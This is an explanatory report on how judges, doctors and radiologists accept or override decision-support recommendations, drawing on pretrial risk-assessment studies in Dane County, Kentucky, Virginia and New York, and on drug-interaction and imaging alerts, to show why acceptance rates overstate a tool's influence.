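# How often professionals follow or override decision-support recommendations, and what this predicts about executives using AI

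## What counts as accepting or overriding a recommendation?

A decision-support tool gives a professional a score, an alert or a suggested action and leaves the decision to that person. Many American courts use one when a judge sets the terms of an arrested person's release before trial. Hospitals build them into prescribing software, and radiology departments run them on scans. Managers use them to set prices, order stock and assess job applicants. Most of these tools leave records, so researchers can count how often professionals followed them. Those counts are also the closest thing to field evidence on what executives will do when an AI system writes recommendations for them to approve or reject.

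Professionals override the recommendations of some tools nine times in ten and almost never override those of others. This gap comes partly from how professionals behave and partly from what researchers counted as accepting or overriding a recommendation.

### A judge and a risk score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that four US states and many counties give judges after an arrest. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, describes how it works. The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge, criminal record and missed court dates to predict whether the person will miss a court hearing, whether they will be arrested again before trial, and whether the new arrest will be for a violent offence.

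Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting while another charge is pending. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date last year. For the risk of missing a hearing, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. Those 4 points convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. Those 7 points convert to a 5. For the risk of violence he gets 2 points, and a "violence flag" requires 4. A 23-year-old with the same record would score 4 instead of 5 on the new-arrest scale.

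So far the judge has only a prediction. The recommendation on whether to release the man, and on what terms, comes from a separate document, the Release Conditions Matrix, which local officials write for their own court. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that the matrix pairs each combination of scores with a presumed level of release and lists the conditions at each level, from court-date reminders at the lowest to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring at higher ones. Officials can add rules, such as a higher level for certain violent charges regardless of the scores. Two counties can therefore give our shoplifter identical scores but different recommendations. The judge also hears from the prosecution and the defence, and may know about the man's job and housing. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the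 Public Safety Assessment*, the judge always makes the final decision.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how quickly judges made these decisions in Kentucky, which used an older checklist of its own between 2011 and 2013. Within 24 hours of a booking, a court employee phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The checklist produced a score from 0 to 24, but the judge heard only "low", "moderate" or "high". Until June 2011, the employee could choose whether to mention the risk level, and no recommendation came with it. A state law then began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, though the scoring stayed the same. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

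### A doctor and a drug-interaction alert

A patient takes warfarin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting, and a doctor orders the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole. Together, the two drugs may make the patient bleed more easily. The prescribing software checks the order against a list of known interactions, finds the pair and shows a warning. The doctor then either cancels the order or continues with it.

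Overriding an alert can be good medicine. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, note that a doctor warned about an interaction with warfarin may reasonably continue with the prescription, lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood more often. They gathered records from ten American sites and report that "hard stops", which a user cannot bypass, are rare. Doctors can usually override the alert and pick a reason from a list, such as "will monitor" or "benefit outweighs risk". Two of the sites required a reason and the other eight left it optional. The lists ranged from 3 choices at some sites to 100 at another.

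### A radiologist and a flagged scan

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. A doctor who suspects one orders a CT scan with contrast dye, and a radiologist looks through hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps in the bright vessels. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a hospital system where software checks each scan for a clot as it enters the reading queue. If the software detects one, the scan moves to the top of the queue with a bright orange alert and a preview image, where a heat map marks the suspicious spot. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. The alert usually arrives when the radiologist already has the scan open, so it works more as a second reading than as a way to reorder the queue. The radiologist still dictates a report afterwards.

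The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recognises a class of imaging software that prioritises scans and sends notifications but passes on nothing else from its analysis of the image. Arguably, this software recommends only looking at some scans sooner. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan at once and reports no clot has followed that recommendation but contradicted the software's prediction of a clot.

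### From information to binding rule

Albright lines up the possible arrangements by how much they rely on the algorithm:

1. The person decides with no algorithmic information.
2. The person sees a prediction and decides.
3. The person sees a prediction and a recommendation, and decides.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Kentucky's judges received only a prediction until a June 2011 law added a recommendation. Courts that use the PSA with a matrix also get both. The clot software gives a prediction but no diagnosis. An ordinary drug alert implies a recommendation to reconsider the order, while a hard stop is close to a binding rule.

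A recommendation applies a rule or threshold to a prediction, and somebody has to choose that rule or threshold, though people tend to call the prediction and recommendation together "the algorithm". Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for anyone who scored below 14 points on a risk checklist. Albright calculates that, with the same checklist, a threshold of 4 would have matched how often judges already did this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the same point about turning a probability into a label in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts. Whether a 35% chance of reoffending is "high risk" depends on how one weighs a needless detention against a preventable crime, which more data cannot settle.

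Their review also separates the tool's prediction, the judge's own prediction, and the decision. The tool uses recorded facts such as age and prior convictions. A judge has those facts as well as unrecorded information, such as signs of remorse, and may also be swayed by fatigue or a defendant's manner. The judge may also care about deterrence or retribution, which are not predictions. A judge who agrees entirely with the tool's forecast can therefore still reject the recommendation, and an override rate does not distinguish that judge from one who thinks the forecast is wrong.

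Alerts and defaults are ways of delivering a recommendation. An alert is a message that a particular condition triggers, such as a clash between two drugs. A default is an option that goes ahead unless the person changes it. Some tools combine them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The warning opens with an order already ticked. A doctor who does not want the order has to click "do not order", then either give a reason for overriding the alert or ask for a reminder at the next visit.

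### What the log records

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations after which the professional did what the tool recommended. The override rate is the share after which the professional did something else or dismissed an alert. These definitions are simple, but the records used to calculate the rates contain quite different information.

| | Release recommendation | Drug-interaction alert | Imaging flag |
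|---|---|---|---|
| When the output appears | Before the judge decides | After the doctor has entered an order | Before the report, usually with the scan open |
| What enters the count | Defendants who have a recommendation | Only orders that trigger a warning | All scans, or flagged scans alone |
| What the record holds | The decision, sometimes a brief reason | A click, often with a listed or typed reason | The final report |
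| What counts as an override | Terms other than those recommended | Continuing with the order | A report that contradicts the prediction |

Records of release decisions consist mostly of the outcome. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to track decisions such as release or detention in a case management system. The researcher then works out what the tool recommended and compares it with the decision. Kentucky's data do not show what the judge and the court employee said to each other on the phone. Researchers must also decide which cases to include. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so judges had none to accept or override in those cases. PSA guidance leaves detention out of the matrix, on the ground that the matrix applies only after a judge has decided on release. A researcher therefore has to choose whether to count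 the detention of someone with low scores as an override or exclude it, and that choice changes the override rate.

Drug alerts leave much richer logs, but they are hard to interpret. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), a review of studies of such alerts, found two main ways of counting acceptance. One divides the number of clicks on "accept" by the number of alert windows that appeared. The other searches the patient's chart for a change that fits the advice. If a doctor dismisses a warfarin warning and lowers the dose an hour later, the first method counts an override and the second counts an acceptance. The review concluded that results from the two methods can't be compared. It counts an alert as accepted only if the prescription changes, so clicking "acknowledge" or stating an intention to monitor the patient doesn't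 qualify.

A doctor's click on an alert doesn't always show whether the doctor followed its advice. The override reasons that Wright and colleagues collected include "Order this agent, will stop other drug", which a doctor chooses to override an alert while doing what it advised. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) found doctors in a Seoul hospital's emergency department who appeared to accept an alert by dropping the order, but later entered it again. They counted the same prescription within 48 hours as an override, which their earlier work, based only on log data, had not done, and they asked for a standard definition. Clicking "accept" on the blood-pressure alert only puts the order in a basket, where the doctor can still cancel it.

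Some typed reasons help explain an override, but *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, quotes entries such as "S", "CCCC" and "Gjgfh", from people who evidently just wanted to close the alert.

Some systems do not record how users respond to recommendations. At Heidelberg University Hospital, alerts sit in a separate window that doctors can open, and the software does not register whether anyone has looked. In *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts*, Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues (2024) therefore compared each 24-hour period with the next. They treated an alert's disappearance as a sign of acceptance if the prescription continued. They acknowledge that this method may overcount acceptance, since doctors also change drugs because of side effects or treatment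 schedules.

Definitions differ even among studies with good data. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* counts a response only if the alert led to an action, such as placing an order or just opening a set of suggested orders. *Impact of pharmacist-evaluated clinical decision support system alerts* counts partial compliance as acceptance. Its denominator is also much narrower than most, because it includes only the messages that pharmacists sent to doctors after screening the alerts.

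The clot software has no button for accepting or rejecting a prediction, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues inferred agreement from the radiologist's report. They used language-processing software to extract the diagnosis from each report and compared it with the prediction. The vendor separately logged whether the radiologist's cursor hovered over the alert. Hovering suggests that someone looked at the alert, but not that they believed it. When the report matches the prediction, the radiologist may still have reached the diagnosis without looking at the software.

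### Why the rates do not compare

Even with perfect records, a 10% acceptance rate for drug alerts and a 90% rate for release recommendations would not show that judges trust their tools more than doctors do, mainly because the tools give their output at different points in the decision. A drug alert appears only after the doctor has chosen something that breaks one of the software's rules, so accepting it means changing one's mind. A judge sees the release recommendation before deciding, so the count of accepted recommendations includes all the defendants whom the judge would have released on the same terms anyway (the baseline agreement).

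The same behavior can produce very different rates depending on which decisions are counted. Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions and the software warns about 50 of them. The doctor cancels 5 of those and overrides the other 45 warnings, so the override rate is 90%. If we instead count all 1,000 decisions, as one would in a courtroom, and treat silence as approval, the doctor and the software agree 955 times, a rate of 95.5%. Conversely, if a court's software displayed its recommendation only after a judge had announced a different decision, the cases where they already agreed would no longer be counted, and the acceptance rate would fall even though no judge had behaved differently.

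Imaging falls between the two. The software gives an output for every scan, usually before the radiologist has committed to a diagnosis, so the count includes easy agreements, as it does in court. But most scans show no clot, so a single overall rate would mostly reflect grey marks that nobody had reason to dispute. Separate rates for flagged and unflagged scans are more informative.

These rates don't measure whether the professional or the tool was right. A high override rate may come from doctors correctly ignoring bad warnings, or from alert fatigue, a lasting fall in appropriate responses that researchers attribute to too many, too repetitive or irrelevant alerts. A high acceptance rate may likewise come from good recommendations or from automation bias, which means following a tool's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article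 on hiring, quotes the standard definition, which divides automation bias errors into commission, when a person acts on a wrong prompt, and omission, when a person misses a problem because no prompt came. A log that starts with an alert can't record errors of omission, because they happen when no alert appears.

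## How much of an acceptance rate is the tool's influence?

In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges made the decision that the Public Safety Assessment recommended in 76% of the cases where they saw its output and in 70% of the cases where they did not. Nearly all of that agreement would have happened without the tool, so the 76% alone would make its influence on bail decisions look much larger than it was.

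The 70% is the baseline agreement: how often professionals would choose the recommended action without seeing the recommendation. Subtracting it from the acceptance rate gives the tool's influence:

influence = acceptance rate − baseline agreement

An acceptance rate alone reveals very little about a tool's influence. Even if professionals follow every recommendation, they might have done the same things without the tool. If they follow 76% of recommendations, the tool's influence could be anywhere from 76 percentage points, if they would otherwise have done none of what it recommended, to minus 24, if they would otherwise have done all of it and the tool put them off some.

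### Finding the baseline

Logs can't record what a judge would have decided without seeing the tool's recommendation. An obvious substitute is to compare decisions before and after a court adopts a tool, but courts usually make other changes at the same time. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that around the time Dane County adopted the PSA in 2017, it also cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, began sending text-message reminders of court dates, and issued more citations in place of arrests. With more citations, fewer minor cases reach a judge, so the rate of agreement with the tool could change even if judges ignored it.

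A researcher therefore needs two groups of similar cases, one in which professionals see the output and one in which they don't. An experiment assigns cases to the groups at random. A natural experiment uses groups that an outside event created, such as the 2011 law that gave Kentucky's judges a recommendation for some defendants and not for others.

### The Dane County trial

Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran an experiment with the county from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, court staff printed the PSA scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, and gave copies to the judge and both lawyers. The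 software blocked printing for odd-numbered cases. Because the numbering had nothing to do with the defendant, the odd-numbered cases provide a baseline for how judges decide without the printout.

At the hearing, which usually took three to seven minutes, the judge chose between a signature bond, which let the person leave without depositing any money, and cash bail, which required them to deposit the full amount first. In both groups the judge had the charges and a police affidavit, heard from both lawyers, and could look up state court records, so the baseline is the decision of a judge who already knew a good deal about the case.

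Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts for 1,891 people from the first year of the trial:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without the printout | Cases with the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
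| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| All | | 943 | 948 |

Without the printout, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%). With it, the two matched in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%). The printout's influence is the difference, about 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points (standard error 2.0). Judges without the printout differed from the recommendation about 30% of the time, so the printout removed roughly a fifth of the disagreement.

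Judges who did not see the PSA printout gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases. A tool that recommended a signature bond in every case, using no information about the defendant, would have matched 74.8% of their decisions, compared with 69.9% for the PSA's recommendations.

Judges who did not receive the PSA made decisions that matched its recommendations 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review mistakes this baseline for the acceptance rate, reporting that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time.

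The overall rates also hide a large difference between the two recommendations. Judges followed the signature bond recommendation far more often than the cash bail one, but it seems to have influenced them less. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it, an influence of about 8 points. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge chose one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it, an influence of about 3.5 points, which is small enough that chance could account for it.

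These two shifts almost cancelled out. Judges set cash bail more often for people the tool rated as risky and less often for the rest, and they issued exactly 705 signature bonds both with and without the printout. Imai and colleagues compared the overall mix of decisions and concluded that the PSA had little overall impact. The printout barely changed how many people got each kind of bond, but it did change who got them. The 5.6 points is also a net figure, so if the printout pushed some decisions away from the recommendation, it changed more decisions than that.

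The trial cannot separate the recommendation's effect from that of the rest of the printout. One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, acted as the judge in the overwhelming majority of these hearings. He told Greiner and colleagues that he first read the score for missing court and the record of missed court dates, then checked for a pending case, and then looked at the score for new arrests. He paid less attention to the recommendation, which he suspected came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. Some of the 5.6 points may therefore come from the printout's tidy summary of the defendant's record. Some may also come through the lawyers, because Hanson often asked them to explain why they wanted something different from the printout.

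Hanson also said that, as he grew familiar with the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in the odd-numbered cases. If he acted on those guesses, the baseline already contains some of the tool's influence, and the 5.6 points understates the PSA's effect in a court that had never used it. The research papers count only each person's first hearing in the trial, since a judge who has seen someone's scores before can remember them. This limits the problem but cannot remove it. Because Hanson made most of the decisions, the trial is also much better evidence about him than about judges in general.

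*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also reports a modest but statistically significant shift towards the recommendations over the full 30 months of data. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference was people getting bail of $500 or less instead.

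The county ended randomization before these results were available. In a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. After that date the county could still calculate an acceptance rate, but it had no new odd-numbered cases to compare it with.

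### Did the printout make decisions more accurate?

The tool's influence can make decisions better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by whether the defendant would be arrested again if released on a signature bond. Cash bail for someone who would not be arrested again is a false positive, and a signature bond for someone who would be is a false negative. They count all other decisions as correct.

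Researchers can't count these errors directly because they see the relevant outcome only for people the judge released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Without the printout, 705 people got signature bonds, and arrest records show what they did next. The other 238 got cash bail. Some of them paid and went free, but researchers don't know how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

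These 238 people might not have behaved like released people of the same age and with the same record, because the judge may have set bail based on something in the police affidavit that the dataset lacks. In that case the two groups differ even where their recorded facts match, and assuming they would have behaved alike makes the judge look worse than he is. Employers have the same problem when they test a hiring tool, since they never see how the people they rejected would have performed.

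Randomisation lets researchers work out the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the two groups, though not how much there was in either. Because chance decided who got a printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which researchers can see was correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive they can't detect. So if the share of correct releases is one point higher in one group, the share of false positives must be one point lower in that group.

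Imai and colleagues report that without the printout, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and had no new arrest. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. False negatives, which researchers can count directly, fell from 211 (22.4%) to 202 (21.3%). Together, these changes make the error rate 1.7 points lower with the printout, but the margin of error is about 7 points in either direction.

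The journal version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used slightly updated data and found no statistically significant change in either kind of error, overall or by race or sex. This is only weak evidence that the printout doesn't help. A printout that changes a net 6 decisions in 100 will probably prevent at most 6 errors in 100, and an improvement that small would be hard to detect with 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

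New arrests are also a slightly odd measure in Wisconsin, where judges may legally set only as much bail as is needed to bring the defendant back to court. The 2024 version of the paper also tested missed court dates and new violent offences, and found no significant improvement in those either.

Danser and colleagues used the full sample and found that 28% of people with a printout and 27% of those without one had a new arrest or citation. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. A professional's impression of how much a tool helps is evidently much less reliable than a comparison group. Hanson had called the PSA "the best tool I have" and said he would be "astonished" if it made no difference to missed court dates, new offences or time in jail.

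Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been bad at telling risky from safe defendants in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also barely affect behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If so, even perfect recommendations, followed every time, could have prevented few missed hearings or new offences.

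### The tool without the judge

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues knew what it recommended in every case. When it recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond instead, they could see whether the person stayed out of trouble, and they counted each person who did as an error for the tool. When the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, they couldn't see how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the range of results that these unknown outcomes allow.

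Even with that uncertainty, the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, particularly on non-white defendants. The two generally did not differ significantly in false negatives, which are releases followed by a new arrest. Whether the judge or the tool is better overall depends on how bad one thinks each error is. The results clearly favour the judge if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. They are inconclusive below that ratio, and don't clearly favour the tool at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The abstract's claim that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" is therefore too strong for someone who considers the two errors equally bad.

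The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a now-outdated language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices, too, were harsher than the judge's and included more unnecessary cash bail.

If the judge is at least as good as the tool, it isn't clear that the tool should have more influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best rule was to show the printout only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag. That rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

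### Easy cases, repeated alerts and unread recommendations

An acceptance rate also depends on the mix of cases. If Dane County had more easy cases, so that the tool recommended a signature bond for 90% of defendants instead of about 64%, and the judge responded to each recommendation exactly as before, the acceptance rate would rise from 76% to 85%, while the tool's influence would fall from 5.6 points to about 4. The judge would appear to rely on the tool more, although only the mix of cases had changed. The same caution applies to figures such as New York City's on how often judges' decisions align with a release tool.

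The Dane County trial's denominator leaves out some easy cases, because people arrested for misdemeanours could pay a standard bail and leave before any hearing. Other people were back in court within the year and were counted again, which is why the interim report by Greiner and colleagues covers 2,262 hearings while the later papers use 1,891 people from the same period.

The acceptance rate for drug alerts can change greatly depending on whether we count alerts or patients. Suppose ten patients trigger alerts. Nine of them trigger one each, and the doctor changes the prescription for six. The tenth stays in hospital for three weeks and triggers the same alert every day. The doctor has already decided that the drug combination is acceptable, so he overrides the alert all 21 times. The acceptance rate is 6 out of 30 alerts, or 20%, but 6 out of 10 patients, or 60%. The first rate is a fair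 indication of how often the software interrupts doctors for nothing, and the second is closer to how often it changes a patient's treatment.

Baseline agreement also differs between tools. It is low for drug alerts, because it includes only orders that the doctor would soon have corrected anyway. If doctors accept 10% of alerts and would have corrected 2% of the flagged orders unprompted, the alerts' influence is 8 percentage points. That would be more than the PSA's 5.6 points, even though the alerts have a far lower acceptance rate.

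Finally, a recommendation can count as accepted even if the decision-maker never read it. Defendants in Dane County could ask a circuit judge to review their bail later, and the PSA printout was available at those reviews. Greiner and colleagues report that few judges chose to consult it. A researcher comparing the review decisions with the recommendations would still find plenty of agreement, and would have to count it as acceptance unless a record showed who had opened the printout.

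Unread recommendations also lower a tool's measured influence. If judges read half of the printouts and the measured influence is 3 points, the influence in the cases where they read them is 6 points, assuming that an unread printout changes nothing. The 3-point figure is the right one for a court deciding whether to buy the tool, while the 6-point figure better reflects how judges respond to its advice. However, judges may choose to read the printouts mainly when they are already unsure.

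## How often do judges follow risk assessment recommendations?

Most published records from other American courts show less agreement than Dane County's 76%. In Kentucky, the typical judge rejected the recommended release terms about two-thirds of the time. New York City's judges released people as recommended in 83% of misdemeanour cases but only 30% of violent felony cases. Neither place randomly withheld the tool's output from judges, so there is no reliable estimate of how often they would have agreed with the tool without seeing its output.

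### Kentucky

Kentucky's courts had scored defendants' risk in some form since the 1970s, but judges used the scores inconsistently. A June 2011 law made the assessment mandatory in setting bail and recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Legislators wanted fewer people in jail and prison because a decade of growth in the incarcerated population had strained the state budget.

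In a brief for the American Constitution Society, economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants on those terms. Some judges did so for more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never did.

When a judge sets bail, the defendant doesn't necessarily stay in jail, because many defendants pay it. Before the law, 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got out before trial, with or without paying bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, all of these defendants would have got out. The share actually rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below 63%.

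Release without bail rose more sharply, by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). The two increases don't cover exactly the same defendants, but the gap between them suggests that most of the people the law spared from bail would have paid it and been released anyway. By the start of 2016, more than half of the 13-point gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the site that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

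Kentucky's judges followed far fewer recommendations than Dane County's, but Kentucky's law may at first have changed more decisions. The 13-point jump in Kentucky is more than twice the 5.6-point effect of the PSA printout in Dane County, though the comparison is rough because Kentucky's figure comes from before and after a reform, not from a randomised trial. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without payment for many people whom judges had been requiring to pay, so judges could reject many of the recommendations and still change many decisions by following the rest.

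### Virginia

Virginia's judges use a risk score later in the process, at sentencing. The state's legislature asked its sentencing commission to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders who were least likely to reoffend, so that judges could keep them out of prison or jail. The state adopted the resulting tool statewide in 2002. It covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend prison or jail. If the score is low enough, the tool recommends "diversion", which means probation or another community sentence or, for someone facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

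Judges follow fewer than half of these recommendations. In 2016, 46% of eligible offenders scored as low risk, and 42% of those received an alternative sentence (Garrett and Monahan, *Judging Risk*, 2020). Stevenson and Doleac's brief puts the median judge's rate at about 40%, with the strictest judges near 20% and the most lenient near 70%.

Comparing people who score just below the cutoff with people who score just above it gives an estimate of the recommendation's influence, because the two groups are nearly alike except that only those below get a diversion recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated after sentencing, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. Virginia judges accept the recommendation about 40% of the time, yet it changed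 decisions by about as much as the one in Dane County, which judges accept 76% of the time. The Virginia estimate applies only to people near the cutoff, and judges may respond differently to someone with a very low score.

Diversion did not become more common after the state adopted the tool. The rate among eligible offenders went from 34% to 33%, and the share who went to jail or prison went from 81% to 82%. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the changes cancelled out, much as they did in Dane County. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that these changes reduced reoffending.

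Judges departed from the tool's recommendations partly because of how they treat young defendants. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual rise was 4 points.

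Judges also seemed to use the score less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac read as a sign that they did not find it useful. Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019) interviewed Virginia judges for *Risk and Resources* and found that some embraced the tool while others knew nothing about what it did or the evidence behind it.

Virginia judges follow the state's sentencing guidelines as a whole about twice as often as they follow the diversion recommendation. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports that sentences agreed with the guidelines in 81.4% of 17,866 cases in fiscal year 2025, with rates ranging from 63% to 90% across the state's 31 judicial circuits. Like the diversion recommendation, the guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who departs from them must give a written reason.

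I would not conclude from this that judges trust guidelines and distrust risk scores.

Judges can agree with the guidelines more easily, because the guidelines recommend a range and any sentence within it counts as agreement. When the guidelines recommended more than six months and judges stayed within the range, 76% of the sentences fell below its midpoint. The commission also studies judges' reasons for departing when it considers revisions, so the guidelines can move towards what judges already do. It attributes a recent rise in agreement on robbery sentences to guidelines that better reflect judges' sentencing patterns. The diversion tool, by contrast, was meant to change what judges did.

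### New York City

Staff from New York's Criminal Justice Agency interview people in courthouse holding cells before they first see a judge. They combine the answers with the person's criminal record to produce a score from 0 to 25, where a higher score means the person is more likely to attend every court date. The judge and both lawyers then receive one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (letting the person go on a promise to return), "consider all options", or anything except release on recognizance.

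Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The cases exclude people who received a ticket to appear in court later, because the agency doesn't interview them. "Release" in the table means release on recognizance.

| | Violent felony | Nonviolent felony | Misdemeanour |
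|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 79% | 77% | 92% |
| Judge ordered release | 25% | 42% | 78% |
| Judge followed a recommendation to release | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| Judge followed a recommendation against release | 96% | 89% | 75% |

Across all charges, judges followed roughly 70% of the recommendations to release. That average mostly reflects misdemeanours, which make up two-thirds of the cases.

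In violent felony cases, judges followed nearly every recommendation against release but fewer than a third of those in favour. Recommendations against release are easier to follow, because supervised release, bail and detention all comply with them, while only release on recognizance complies with a recommendation to release. Judges also denied release on recognizance in 75% of all violent felony cases, so they would often have matched a recommendation against it without reading it. When the tool recommended release in these cases, judges ordered it 30% of the time, chose the milder override of supervised release 29% of the time, and set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time.

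In violent felony cases, judges followed recommendations to release in 48% of assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapons cases. Even when defendants had a perfect score of 25, judges released them in only 39% of violent felony cases, although an earlier validation study found that 96% of people with that score attended every court date.

New York's law makes these overrides harder to explain than they would be elsewhere. Judges there may not set bail because they think someone is dangerous. They are supposed to choose whatever is necessary to bring the person back to court, and people facing violent felony charges are, if anything, more likely than others to come back. But the law also requires judges to consider factors including, since 2022, any history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this tension but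 still conclude that judges release too few people.

The boroughs differed most on nonviolent felonies. Judges followed recommendations to release in 72% of these cases in the Bronx, 58% in Brooklyn, and between 39% and 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges released more people whichever way the recommendation went, so their high rate doesn't show that they were more deferential. They were the least likely to follow recommendations against release, rejecting them in a third of nonviolent felony cases and half of misdemeanour cases.

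Among people charged with violent felonies, judges also followed recommendations for release less often for Black people (26%) and Hispanic people (32%) than for white people (43%). The tool recommended release for almost identical shares of the three groups (78%, 78% and 77%), so the disparity came from the judges' decisions. The gap of 17 points between Black and white people shrank to 9 after Goh and colleagues accounted for differences in charges, criminal record, housing and other factors. Judges seem to have penalised people for old warrants, convictions and unstable housing, all of which the score already includes. The remaining 9 points need not come from overt bias, since the data contain only broad categories of charge and judges know more about each case.

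Goh and colleagues do not claim that the recommendations influenced judges. They could not tell how often judges considered the recommendations at all, and they warn that agreement may be largely coincidental. Prosecutors' requests may matter more than the score, and they may explain some of the differences between boroughs, since each borough has its own district attorney.

### Differences between judges

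In both Kentucky and Virginia, some judges usually followed the recommendation and others seldom did. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined why judges differ in this way. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges' age, previous occupation and the area they represented helped to predict how often they followed it, but nothing the researchers knew about the judges explained the other half of the variation. Judges who did not follow the recommendations often gave more weight than the tool did to a defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

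The judges who followed the recommendations most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without endangering the public.

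That conclusion is plausible, but the study measures how often judges follow recommendations to release, so a lenient judge who never looks at the score will appear to follow it closely, as the Bronx figures illustrate. The results may therefore reflect judges' leniency more than their use of the tool. The comparison also cannot establish what would happen if a strict judge started to release more people, because that judge might not choose the same people as a lenient colleague does.

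### Why judges override

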